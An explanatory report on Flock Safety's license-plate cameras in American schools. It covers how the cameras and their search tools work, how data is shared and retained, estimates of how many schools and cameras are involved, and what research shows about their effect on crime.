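# Flock Safety license-plate cameras in American schools

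## How does a license-plate camera at a school work?

Flock Safety is an American company that makes automated license-plate readers (ALPRs), which are cameras with software that turns pictures of passing vehicles into searchable records of plate, time and place. Most of the cameras stand along roads, where police use them to look for stolen cars, missing people and suspects. More than 100 public school systems and some 150 colleges and universities in the United States also have them, as Wieland reported in *Flock Cameras Now Have Their Eye On Students* (2026). A school's camera records every vehicle that passes it, and the school can let police departments elsewhere in the country search those records. Much of the argument about the cameras concerns this sharing.

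Flock Safety started in Atlanta in 2017 and sold its first cameras mainly to homeowners' associations and police departments. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras around the country and a valuation of $8.4 billion, according to Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails*. Customers rent the service for one annual fee, which covers permits, installation, upkeep and training, according to Flock Safety's *License Plate Readers*. Cleveland's school district pays $603,000 a year for 201 cameras across 70 buildings, or $3,000 each, according to edCircuit's *Flock Cameras in Schools*. The education news outlet The 74 (2026) found that the Alvin Independent School District, south of Houston, has spent more than $50,000 on eight cameras since 2023.

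Outdoor cameras used to cost far more, largely because crews had to run power and data lines to each one. Flock's cameras use solar panels and the cell network, so a crew can install one within hours. In *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2022) wrote that Flock also gains a commercial advantage by keeping its customers' records in one central database, because every new camera makes the service more useful to the police departments that search it. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, has called the police "our actual end-user", even where a neighborhood or a hospital pays for the camera.

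### Through the pickup line

A mother who drives her blue SUV into the pickup line at her son's school passes a camera on a pole at the entrance to the lot. Cleveland's schools usually have another at the exit. The camera is a small computer that runs a modified version of Android, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. At this stage, AI only detects that a vehicle has entered the scene, so that the camera can send a few still pictures instead of hours of video. Flock says in an undated handout, *What is Flock?*, that the camera deliberately avoids capturing unnecessary details about people, but BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reports that drivers and pedestrians do end up in the pictures.

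Next, the software reads the plate. Ordinary optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text, reports whatever characters it finds. Plates are harder to read because every state has its own designs, some of which stack or shrink the characters. Flock therefore trains its models on plates from all 50 states and retrains them weekly, according to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Each reading comes with a confidence score. Flock marks doubtful readings and sends no alerts on them, but some errors still get through, such as reading the letter O as a zero.

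The software also classifies the SUV itself. Flock calls the result a "vehicle fingerprint" or, in some newer material, a "vehicle signature". It includes the make, body type and color, plus anything that distinguishes the vehicle from others of its model, such as a roof rack, a bumper sticker, a dent or a missing plate. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* quotes a 2024 company presentation that recommends the fingerprint to police when they lack the full plate. This is useful at a school because children rarely write down plate numbers but may well remember a red pickup with a ladder on it, a point Flock Safety's *Back to School* (2021) makes to administrators. In the 2022 paper, Stanley worried about the bumper stickers, since a search for a sticker can be a search for a political opinion.

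The camera sends the record over a cellular connection to Flock's servers. The record contains the plate, the time, the camera's location and the vehicle's features. It does not contain the driver's name, address or phone number, or any biometric data, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). That is accurate, but the plate can still be used to identify people. Police can look up a plate's registered owner, and a school often doesn't need to, because it assigns staff parking and knows which students drive which cars.

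The system then checks each new sighting against a hot list, which is a list of wanted plates. This step involves little AI. According to Flock Safety, the software compares the text of the plate with the text on the list, and Langley adds that the issuing state must also match. The main list comes from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of stolen cars, warrants and similar records. Langley said in 2020 that it included about a quarter of a million wanted vehicles. Another list comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Stanley wrote in 2022 that the cameras downloaded the FBI's list only twice a day, so a recovered car could keep setting off alerts for up to 12 hours.

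A school can also make its own list of vehicles to watch for, the feature Flock advertises most heavily to schools. Flock suggests entering the cars of a suspended student, a disgruntled employee or a registered sex offender. *Flock for Campus Security* adds banned visitors and parents without custody, so that staff can respond "discreetly, quickly and in line with safety plans and court orders". It also advertises alerts when "unfamiliar vehicles" arrive, but doesn't explain what makes a vehicle familiar.

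When a plate matches, the system sends an alert by text message, email or app. Langley calls this "a lead, not a conclusion" and expects an officer to confirm the plate by eye before acting on the alert.

The blue SUV matches nothing on the hot list, so nobody gets an alert, but its record still goes into the database. The alerts don't depend on storing that record, since a plate reader could check each plate against the hot list and discard every sighting that didn't match. Stanley's paper says that such readers would pose few risks to civil liberties, provided the lists were sound. Storing the records lets people search them later. Flock's customers want that too, because a school that finds a broken window on Wednesday morning needs to know who drove in on Tuesday night, and none of those cars was on a list at the time.

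Flock automatically deletes each record after a set retention period. The default was 30 days until August 13, 2026, when the company cut it to seven for new law-enforcement customers only. Existing customers keep the period they had, so a school that installed its cameras in 2024 may well still store a month of sightings. The *Back to School* page for administrators still listed 30 days in the autumn of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that investigators can keep particular records longer when they are evidence tied to a case number. Automatic deletion removes only the copies in Flock's system, and edCircuit warns that a screenshot or exported report can remain in someone's email for years.

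### Searching the records

Until the SUV's record expires, people can find it in two main ways. One is an ordinary search, which covers the school's own cameras and any others whose owners have shared them directly with the searcher. According to HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that collects records of Flock searches, the user can search without a plate number by choosing cameras, setting a time range and filtering by color, make or body type. Someone with access to the school's cameras could therefore find the mother's SUV by searching for every blue SUV that came through the entrance on Tuesday afternoon.

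A lookup shows where cameras have recorded a plate over the past 1, 7, 14 or 30 days. A national lookup searches every camera whose owner has joined Flock's nationwide sharing. It accepts only a complete plate number, according to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), so an officer in another state cannot use it to browse a school's parking lot. The officer also doesn't choose which cameras to search. Lt. Blake Hitchcock of the police in Carrollton, Georgia, told The 74 that the system automatically checks all the shared cameras, including those at schools. If the school has joined, an officer three states away who types in the mother's plate will learn that she was in the pickup line at 2:50, even if the officer never meant to search a school. According to the ACLU, Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that three quarters of its law-enforcement customers have enrolled in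 the national lookup.

An audit log records every search of a customer's cameras, including the agency that ran it and the reason it gave, which the user has to pick from a menu. Flock permanently stores the entry in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered, so a national search for a car in Florida appears in the log of a Texas school that the car has never been near. The entry is also kept longer than any sightings of the car, which disappear after a week or a month.

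Flock has since added an AI search tool called FreeForm, which it opened to early users in February 2025. The user types a description in plain language, and the software looks for pictures that match. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) gives the example "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". FreeForm can also search for people, and police have used it that way at least hundreds of times, with queries such as "person on skateboard", according to data behind 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Searching for people requires one of Flock's full video cameras, however, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. At a school that has only plate readers, FreeForm can therefore find vehicles but not people.

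Other functions look for patterns of travel. Flock began selling several of them in March 2025 as part of a more expensive package. One flags a plate that has appeared on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days, which suggests that somebody has swapped plates. Another notifies police when a suspect vehicle turns up in several states. A "convoy" search finds vehicles that cameras often record together. Flock argues that traffickers and organized shoplifters cross state lines and change plates so that a search for one car in one town will miss them. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objects that police used to start with a suspicion and then search, whereas these tools generate the suspicion using logic that nobody outside the company can inspect.

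The same few hundred cars arrive at a school pickup line within the same half hour, bumper to bumper, about 180 days a year. Unless Flock's convoy search has some way of discounting that, two strangers whose children finish school at the same time will look like associates. There is no public evidence that this has happened to anyone.

The functions so far are ones that Flock sells or police already use. Others were only announcements or tests when they came to light:

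- **OS Investigate** would let police search by behavior, with no plate or name to start from. WIRED reconstructed it from exposed files in August 2026, as The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* recounts. One ready-made query looks for likely witnesses by finding the vehicles that appear most often in a neighborhood over 14 days. Near a school, those would mostly belong to parents and staff. Flock says that the tool is still in development with a few police partners and is separate from its plate-reader product.
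- **Video from the plate readers**, as 15-second clips or a live feed, was on its way to police departments in August 2025, according to Stanley (2025), in *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*. Flock was also planning a link to commercial data brokers, which would let an officer "jump from LPR to person".
- **Matching cars to children** at dismissal is a joint project with Raptor Technologies, a school-safety company. Flock Safety (2025) announced it that July and named no school that used it. The camera would check each plate against a list of approved pickups and pair the car with the right student.

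The Raptor project could do the most to change what a school's camera records reveal. A plate reader by itself collects no information about children, but once a school connects it to a pickup list, the records link each arrival to a particular child.

### What one sighting shows, and what thirty days of them show

A single sighting records that a vehicle was at a particular gate at a particular minute, which hundreds of people in the pickup line could also have seen. It does not establish who was driving, since a mother may have lent her SUV to her sister.

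Repeated sightings can reveal people's routines. With one camera at the entrance and another at the exit, a month of records shows when a teacher's car arrived and left on some 20 working days, which is close to a time sheet. If one car collects a child in the first and third weeks of the month and a different car does so in the second and fourth, that strongly suggests shared custody. If a neighbor's minivan replaces the family car every Thursday, somebody is probably carpooling. The cameras do not log passengers, so those last two guesses require knowing which child belongs with which car, and the school's own staff are best placed to know that.

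All of this is inference about what the records would support. But it does make clear why the retention period matters so much. Seven days of sightings cover five school days, enough to show a teacher's usual hours and too few to show that two parents alternate weeks. Thirty days show both. (Someone who saved the results every Friday could of course rebuild the month.)

A plate reader records vehicles, so it largely misses students who walk, and it records a bus carrying 50 children as one plate. BGR reports that Flock's software also catalogs bicycles, though a bicycle has no plate to link it to anyone. The cameras do record parents who drive, staff, delivery drivers, visitors, and students old enough to have a car. As a result, the database is almost entirely about adults at an elementary school but includes many teenagers at a high school.

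### Flock's other devices

Flock's Condor video cameras record people. They can send an alert when a person appears, and they automatically zoom in on people and vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*. TechRadar describes an "AI-powered watch list" that monitors part of a city by video until someone who fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs", comes into view. A Condor over a school door would therefore record the children whom the plate reader at the gate misses. Flock also makes drones, a microphone system called Raven for detecting gunshots, and mobile trailers that carry cameras to places without power.

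There is much less evidence that schools use Flock's other devices than that they use its plate readers. Purchase records, audit logs and named districts document the use of plate readers, while the evidence for the other devices is mostly advertising. *Flock for Campus Security* offers schools video cameras, trailers and gunshot detection, and does not mention drones. Flock Safety (2023) began marketing Raven to school districts in November 2023. Raven alerts campus and local police to a gunshot and saves five seconds of sound as evidence. This marketing doesn't show that schools have installed the devices, but the company clearly wants to sell more to schools. In Clark County, Nevada, where the school district has had access to Flock's plate readers, emails that Aldrete obtained for *Clark County School District has tapped into Flock license plate reader cameras* (2026) revealed a push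 to keep adding new features.

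## How many schools and students do the cameras cover?

Nobody has published a full count. The figure in most articles, more than 100 public school systems, comes from one investigation that The 74 published with The Guardian in February 2026. Its reporters took the number from government procurement records, such as contracts and purchase orders. Aldrete repeated it in August and credited The Guardian, while edCircuit credited The 74. Wieland also used it on November 21.

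The November figure almost certainly repeated an earlier one. Wieland notes that some schools had dropped their cameras by then, and others had presumably bought some, so a new search of the records would probably not have produced the same round number. It is safest to treat "more than 100" as a minimum for February 2026.

Few school districts own Flock cameras, though the cameras are common on American roads. The United States has roughly 13,000 public school districts, so 100 of them is less than 1 percent. Even if the records missed four districts for every one they included, the share would be about 4 percent.

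Wieland's other figure, some 150 colleges and universities, must come from a different source, because The 74 gave a number only for school systems. It is twice the number in The Bulwark's *The Next Frontier of the Deportation Wars*, which in July 2026 described a campaign against Flock at 75 universities and colleges with publicly known contracts. Both numbers could be right, since the campaign may not have found every contract, but 75 is safer to quote. On either count, colleges are more likely than school districts to have the cameras, because there are only about 4,000 colleges. College installations can be small compared with that of Cleveland's school district, which has 201 cameras. California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo has 17, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison had eight in March 2026, according to a student newspaper's report listed in Stop Flock's *Articles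 & Evidence*, a campaign site's digest of news.

### The number of students

Jalopnik ran Wieland's article under a headline with "hundreds of thousands under surveillance". If that means students, some arithmetic can test it.

Alvin, the Texas district with eight cameras, has 30,000 students, according to The 74. Cleveland has roughly 34,000. Licking Heights, an Ohio district that began with four cameras, has about 5,000, and Huffman, northeast of Houston, has about 4,000. These four districts have about 73,000 students in total, well short of hundreds of thousands, but that total excludes more than 96 other districts.

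A reasonable guess is that hundreds of thousands of students attend districts that have bought cameras, though that may be low. American public schools enroll about 49 million students, an average of nearly 3,800 per district, so 100 average districts would have about 380,000. If the other districts were as large as these four, the total would be closer to 1.8 million, but that is probably much too high because reporters tend to write about big districts.

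The number of cameras in a district is a poor guide to how many students they record. Cleveland has nearly three cameras for each building it covers. At that rate, the eight cameras in Alvin, a district of 30,000 students, would cover three buildings. Licking Heights put its first four around the high school and the middle school, leaving out the elementary schools. Nobody has published how many students regularly arrive in a car that a school's camera photographs, which is probably the number parents would most like to know.

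The student count also depends on which districts are included. Clark County, Nevada, has no cameras of its own, but its nearly 300,000 students are enough by themselves to justify the headline.

### What it means for a school to "have" Flock cameras

Clark County shows that a school system can be involved with Flock in different ways. News coverage describes at least four arrangements, and the count of 100 school systems includes only districts that pay for the cameras themselves.

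A district that pays for its cameras, as Alvin and Cleveland do, also decides who else may search the records. That decision can matter more than the number of cameras. *CMSD said outside agencies searched its Flock data 130,000 times* (Wild, 2026) reports that an audit in Cleveland found that law enforcement from outside the area had run 92 percent of the searches. The cameras aren't always at schools, either. According to The 74, some of those it investigated are on utility poles at intersections and along busy commercial streets. School-owned cameras in these places mostly photograph people who have no business with the school system.

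Clark County's school police, by contrast, could search cameras that other agencies and businesses maintained around Las Vegas, though the district had no Flock cameras on its own property. Dropping a child off at school there creates no record in a school's database, but the police could look for a student's or teacher's car elsewhere. No one knows how many districts have this kind of access. Audit logs would be a better way to find them than purchase records, since HaveIBeenFlocked's collection of searches includes about 70 that Clark County's school police made in 2025.

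Other cameras stand at the edge of a school, or on its grounds, but belong to a city or county. *Smile, you're on Flock*, by Venkatesh, Swaminathan and Kwan, describes a camera on a pole at a street corner outside Carlmont High School in San Mateo County, California. Because it is on a public street, it most likely belongs to a local government. Stanwood, Washington, had to review the locations of its 14 cameras in the spring of 2026 because a new state law restricts them near schools, according to a newspaper report that Stop Flock lists. A city or county camera records cars in the pickup line just as a school's own camera would, but if someone objects, the school board has no contract to cancel and no audit log to read.

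Speed cameras in school zones are the least visible arrangement. Hillsborough County, Florida, has contracts for them with RedSpeed that include licenses for Flock Wing, a product that connects other makers' cameras to Flock's system. In an analysis for the website Have I Been Flocked?, H.C. van Pelt found the licensing clause and concluded that the speed cameras send continuous video into Flock's network. Stop Flock's digest summarizes that analysis and another by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which counted six traffic-enforcement companies that work with Flock. The licenses are good evidence that the cameras can connect to Flock, but weaker evidence that they all do. There is no national figure for how many school zones this affects.

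### What procurement records miss

Only the first of these arrangements reliably produces a purchase record that names both Flock and a school district. Clark County got its access at no extra cost, according to a Flock representative's emails, and a police foundation signed the memorandum behind it. A city's camera outside a high school appears in the city's purchase records. Hillsborough County's vendor is RedSpeed, so a search of the records for Flock could miss that contract.

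The count is probably too low for other reasons too. Private schools leave no public procurement records. A small district may be able to buy two cameras, at about $3,000 a year each, without the board vote or public tender that would make the purchase easy to find. A parents' association or a nearby business could donate a camera. How often any of this happens is unknown.

The 100 districts may also include some that no longer have cameras, because a purchase record proves only that a district signed up. A district that bought cameras in 2023 and removed them in 2025 might still be counted. This seems a smaller problem than the omissions, because Flock was growing quickly in those years and most of the well-known cancellations are recent.

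Two better methods exist. Flock could publish a list of its school customers, which would quickly answer most of the question. If it doesn't, researchers could request audit logs from many districts, as they did for The 74's investigation, which obtained logs from six districts, all in Texas.

### The number of cameras nationwide

The size of Flock's whole network matters to schools because a school that joins the national lookup adds its cameras to that network. Rawlins-Wilson (2026) explains in *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* that Flock and its competitors don't publish a precise tally or a map. Outsiders have therefore worked out many totals, using different methods. In August 2026, Flock told reporters that it had over 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

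The best check on that statement is a set of Flock's own device records. Joshua Michael, a cybersecurity researcher, says he found in November 2025 that anyone could query them without logging in. He also says he emailed Flock about it, followed up twice and received one reply. He downloaded the data in December and published an account of it in January 2026.

The file has 335,701 rows, one for each device. DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) shows that this total, which some people have repeated as a count of cameras, also includes gunshot microphones, processing units and a few dozen pieces of drone equipment. About a third of the devices were either still in planning or already out of service. Flock's plate-reader models account for 183,858 rows. Of those, 41,281 were planned and 18,939 decommissioned, which leaves 123,638 plate readers in service.

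DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras, and the larger number would have helped its case, so its correction deserves some trust. But the correction relies on Flock having kept each device's status up to date.

Flock's own records show 123,638 cameras in service in December 2025, so the total of some 90,000 that The 74 reported in February 2026 was too low when it appeared. The company's figure of 120,000 that August is therefore not evidence that the network grew by a third in six months. The 74's figure may have come from an audit log, as several early totals did. These logs list how many cameras a single national search reached. A search by Dallas police in March 2025 reached more than 77,000 devices in 6,500 networks, according to The Bulwark, and one by Texas authorities that May reached more than 83,000 cameras, according to The Record's *Schools are next for Flock Safety's automatic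 license place reader cameras*. The 74 gave its total in the same form, as 90,000 cameras "across 7,000 networks". If it came from the same kind of log, it left out every camera whose owner had not joined the national lookup. Flock has said that three quarters of its police customers have joined, and 90,000 is 73 percent of 123,638. But this is an inference, and the match could be a coincidence.

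Volunteers have produced a separate set of totals by reporting the cameras they see. Their main map, DeFlock, had more than 76,000 plate readers of all brands in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). By August 20 it had 133,607, of which about 110,000 were Flock's. Most of that increase came from more people looking for cameras rather than from new installations. By late September, DeFlock The USA's map had 115,062 Flock cameras. The company's records list 123,638, so the site concludes that volunteers had found 93 percent of the network. The true share was probably a little lower, because the records were nine months old by then and Flock had presumably added cameras since. Still, the two totals were produced independently and are within 10 percent of each other. Sherman (2026), in *The Staggering Number Of Flock Cameras That Dot US Highways*, gave a lower total of 104,883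 that month.

| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 83,000 | Flock cameras that one national search reached | The Record |
| December 2025 | 123,638 | Flock plate readers in service, from the company's device records | DeFlock The USA |
| February 2026 | about 90,000 | Flock cameras in 7,000 networks, possibly only shared ones | The 74 |
| February 2026 | over 76,000 | Plate readers of all brands on a volunteer map | Michigan Public |
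| August 2026 | over 120,000 | Flock cameras, by the company's own statement | Axios |
| August 2026 | 133,607 | Plate readers of all brands on a volunteer map | Rawlins-Wilson |
| September 2026 | 104,883 | Flock cameras in 49 states | Sherman |
| September 2026 | 115,062 | Flock cameras on a volunteer map | DeFlock The USA |
| November 2026 | over 145,000 | Flock cameras, as press coverage described them | No known origin |

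None of the other counts of Flock's cameras is close to the last figure, 145,000. On December 5, DeFlock The USA's *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026) still used the older total.

Most likely, someone mistook a count of all brands for a count of Flock's alone. DeFlock The USA's map showed 142,848 active plate readers of every brand on September 27, and at the rate volunteers were adding them, it would have passed 145,000 in early October. The figure may instead include Flock's video cameras, called Condors. The device records list 13,231 of them in service. Adding those would bring the December 2025 total to almost 137,000, and a year of new installations could account for the rest. Or Flock may have built about half of the plate readers it was planning. Unless the figure's source is found, "more than 120,000" is the better total to use.

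Schools own a small part of this network. If 100 districts each had eight cameras, as Alvin does, they would have 800 in total, well under 1 percent of Flock's plate readers. If each had as many as Cleveland, the total would be about 20,000, or one in six of Flock's plate readers. The real share is surely much closer to the lower figure, because few districts have 70 buildings to put cameras on.

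## Why do schools buy the cameras, and do they make schools safer?

Schools buy the cameras to learn when a particular car arrives and to find out afterward which cars were there. Administrators hope this will make children safer, but nobody seems to have published a study testing whether plate readers do so at schools. The closest evidence comes from police departments. It suggests the cameras reduce car theft somewhat, but the evidence that they reduce violence, which parents fear most, is much weaker.

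### The reasons schools give

A school can order a man who threatened a teacher to stay off its property, but the front office may not recognize him or his car. If his plate is on the school's list, staff get an alert when he drives in. Similarly, if a court in a custody dispute has barred a father from collecting his daughter, an alert can let staff know he is in the parking lot before he reaches the door. If a child goes missing, the records may show whether a suspect's car entered or left the campus, a use that edCircuit mentions in connection with AMBER Alerts, the public notices about abducted children.

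Theft and vandalism are less frightening but more common. In Licking Heights, the Ohio district that began with four cameras, the safety supervisor named both, along with unauthorized access and people coming onto school property after being barred from it. The superintendent, Kevin Miller, told Flock Safety (2024) that the system lets a district of any size be "proactive instead of reactive". His testimonial is part of the seller's marketing, so it helps explain why the district bought the cameras but is poor evidence that they worked. The price also helps explain the enthusiasm. At the $3,000 a camera that Cleveland pays, four cameras would cost $12,000 a year, or less than $2.50 for each of the district's 5,000 students. Cleveland's contract comes to nearly $18 a student.

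Fear of shootings has probably persuaded more school boards to buy the cameras than theft has. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Four months later the school board of Fulton County, Georgia, approved Flock cameras for all its schools for about $626,300, according to Flock Safety's *Fulton County Schools to Install Flock Cameras Across All Schools* (2022), which summarizes a local television report. At Cleveland's price, that would pay for just over 200 cameras for a year. The superintendent, Mike Looney, spoke of tragedies on campuses around the country and admitted he couldn't promise that "nothing will happen", only that the district was doing all it knew how to do.

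Fulton County paid for its cameras with a local sales tax that Georgia reserves for capital projects. edCircuit suggests that boards ask whether lighting, security staff or mental-health support would do more good than cameras. Fulton could have spent this money on lighting or locks, but not on more counselors. The board also authorized another $6 million for safety that year, so the cameras were a small part of the total.

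Another Georgia district also acted after Uvalde, or perhaps it was Fulton again, because Flock Safety's *Georgia School System Serving Nearly 100,000 Students Sees Improved Crime Deterrence* doesn't name it. This district already had thousands of live video cameras and sensors on its outside doors. Its safety director formed a committee of parents, teachers, police officers and others, and then put plate readers around more than 100 schools. The staff have since found everyday uses for them, such as studying traffic at pickup time, catching people who dump trash in school dumpsters, and checking on a child whose usual car hasn't turned up. (Elsewhere, school police have used plate readers to check whether enrolled children live inside the district.)

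In its account of that district, Flock promises "improved crime deterrence" but gives no crime figures. Under "Key Results" it lists the share of parents who worry about gun violence, the share of teachers who want to quit or transfer, and the share of students who skip class because they feel unsafe. Those numbers come from national surveys, not from the district. Flock also reports that parents, students and staff feel safer because they can see the cameras. That may well be true, and a school might reasonably value it, but it doesn't show that they are safer.

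McCarthy (2026) reports in *Syracuse's Flock readers may have been removed, but the readers still flourish* that Syracuse University and the school district of Baldwinsville, New York, both defended their cameras in the fall of 2026, despite that year's backlash. But Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told The Record that schools tend to adopt such technology without consulting parents, and that it diverts scarce money "without actually achieving the intended goal".

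### The plan for school dismissal

Woelfel was responding to the joint project with Flock that Raptor Technologies (2025) announced on July 28, 2025. The project is meant mainly to make dismissal faster and less chaotic. When a camera reads the plate of a car that a family has registered, Raptor's DismissalSafe software shows staff which students to send out. At many schools, a teacher with a radio does this job by reading names off cards in windshields.

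The two companies later put more emphasis on security. At GSX, a security industry conference, a presenter argued that schools leave too much of dismissal to teachers, and that this slows it down and can put students in danger. In the workflow on the slides, school resource officers, the police assigned to schools, would get an immediate alert about a flagged vehicle, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *GSX School Safety Session Urges Multi-Use Tech Adoption*.

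There is no public evidence that any school has put the system into use. Raptor, which has some 60,000 schools as customers, wrote that schools "can now automatically identify vehicles", but neither company named a district that had signed up. A school may be using it quietly, or the project may have stalled.

Even if the software works perfectly, it will match children to cars, not drivers, so someone will still have to check who is driving. The software would approve a father who has lost custody if he drove the family's registered minivan, and it would not recognize a grandmother's rental car.

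### Do plate readers reduce crime?

A plate number may help police find the burglar after a school burglary. The camera can prevent the burglary only if it scares the burglar off, or if an earlier arrest has left him in custody. Researchers therefore measure both how much crime people report and the clearance rate, which is the share of reported crimes that police close, usually with an arrest.

The strongest early studies were randomized experiments. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned patrols with license-plate readers to 15 of 30 high-crime spots in two neighboring jurisdictions. They found no detectable effect on crime. In *Micro Places*, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University, where Lum works, rates the experiment "very rigorous" and its outcome "no evidence of an effect".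 In a second experiment, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, Taylor and colleagues (2012) found that readers helped police recover more stolen cars and make more arrests, but thefts did not decline.

Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes a 2013 experiment by Koper, Taylor and Woods in which some officers patrolled with plate readers and others patrolled the same way but checked plates by hand. In the following weeks, drug crime fell on the routes with readers and rose on the others, possibly because dealers had moved. Car theft fell only on the routes where officers checked plates by hand.

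These experiments tested readers on patrol cars, which spend only a few minutes at any one spot. A school's camera stays at one gate all day, so studies of fixed readers are more relevant, though none is randomized. Koper and Lum studied a large fixed network in Charlotte, North Carolina, in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (2019). Police solved more car thefts and robberies in the parts of the city with the most cameras. According to the Reason Foundation, however, chance could explain the improvement once the researchers accounted for differences between the cases. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *LPR Deployment in the Field* reports tentative evidence of modest gains in solving those two crimes.

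Atlantic City is the closest match to a school's layout because it is on a barrier island and its police put readers on every road in and out, much as a school might at its gates. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) found that shootings, car thefts and property crime declined afterward, although violent crime as a whole did not. But the city launched another anti-crime program in the same month, so the study can't show which of the two caused the declines.

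The largest study by far is a working paper from the summer of 2026. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers, compared crime in places where 216 police agencies switched on their first Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 with crime in places that had none. They write in City Journal that car theft fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison group over the following year. The decline lasted all year, and other property crime fell less, which is what one would expect if the cameras were responsible. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not pay for the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

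In *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, West (2026) urges caution. West works for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing cities over plate readers, but his main points come from Mourtgos and Adams's own paper. Only 168 of the 216 agencies had data from both before and after the cameras arrived. Agencies that bought cameras already had more car theft, and theft may fall anyway in a city that buys them at the height of a crime wave. The arrest rate for car theft rose by 15.9 percent, but the rise began in the three months before the cameras went live. Mourtgos and Adams say that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft. That push could also have reduced thefts. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) concludes that the paper did not demonstrate a causal effect.

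The paper also found that car theft fell by only 5.2 percent relative to other property crime. If that figure and the 11 percent describe the same places, other property crime must have fallen by about 6 percent. Roughly half of the drop in car theft may therefore have been part of a general decline, although the drop in other property crime was small enough to be due to chance. The 11 percent is still the best estimate available, but it is more likely to be too high than too low.

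The rise in arrests is also small in absolute terms. Police nationwide cleared 8.2 percent of reported car thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 15.9 percent increase would bring that to about 9.5 percent.

These findings don't transfer easily to schools. Mourtgos and Adams studied whole towns, where the typical agency had 23 cameras after a year, and they did not examine violent crime, which worries most parents more than the safety of their cars. A study of schools should be feasible, since districts already record thefts, trespassing and fights, and many installed their cameras on different dates. edCircuit recommends that each district publish yearly counts of alerts, confirmed matches, false alerts and incidents in which the cameras helped. If even 20 districts did so, researchers could begin to determine whether the cameras make schools safer.

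### Flock's figures for solved crimes

Flock's own figures are much larger. The company says police use its technology to solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. According to Forbes, the 10 percent figure comes from a white paper in which two Flock employees and two academics analyzed data from 246 Flock customers. Forbes showed the paper to six criminal-justice academics, who criticized it. 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* reports that one of the researchers who had overseen the work later questioned how it was done.

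The white paper relies on a survey of police departments that pay for the cameras. These departments have some reason to view the purchase favorably, and they may differ from departments that never bought the cameras. The larger problem is what counts as solving a crime with Flock. Suppose a shop clerk recognizes a thief and gives police the name, and an officer then uses Flock to find the thief's car. The camera helped, but the police would probably have solved the case without it. To show that Flock solves 10 percent of crime, researchers would need to know how many of those cases would otherwise have gone unsolved.

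The two measures can give very different results for stolen cars. In a 2026 survey of nearly 700 departments, more than 40 percent of Flock's customers said that its technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen cars in their area. But Mourtgos and Adams found no overall improvement in the recovery of stolen cars, although the typical recovered car came back about six hours sooner. Both findings can be true if the cameras often spot cars that their owners or a passing patrol would have found anyway.

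The white paper also estimates that a typical department will clear 9.1 percent more crime if it adds one camera per sworn officer, according to SecurityInformed. A department with 50 officers would have to add 50 cameras, at a cost of about $150,000 a year. Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters, should be a good place to see such an effect, because its police can draw on a network of more than 28,000 cameras of various kinds. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found no rise in the city's clearance rates in FBI data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that more cameras reliably solve more crime, though it doesn't prove that the cameras are useless, because clearance rates can stay flat for many reasons.

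### Which threats could a school's camera catch?

A plate reader can warn a school about a car only if someone has already put that car on a list. It therefore works best for detecting a known person in a known vehicle, such as a barred visitor or a father without custody. Even they can avoid detection by borrowing a car or parking around the corner and walking in.

School shooters are usually current or former students. The system doesn't flag an enrolled student's car when it arrives each morning unless someone has already become worried enough to list its plate. If the student comes by bus, there is no plate to read. A school that knew of a threat could list the plate, but it would have better options, such as talking to the student and the family or calling the police.

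The Uvalde shooting prompted some of these purchases, but it would have been hard to prevent with the cameras. The gunman, a former student, arrived in his grandmother's pickup shortly after shooting her at her home, so the truck was very unlikely to have been on any list. Police reached the building within minutes but waited more than an hour to confront him, so a slightly earlier warning might not have changed much.

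An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. After a car passes the gate, staff may have a minute or two to notice the message, look at the picture and lock the doors before the driver reaches the building. A district gets very little protection if its alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads during lunch. *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many tests of plate readers and concluded that their effect depends heavily on how an organization uses them.

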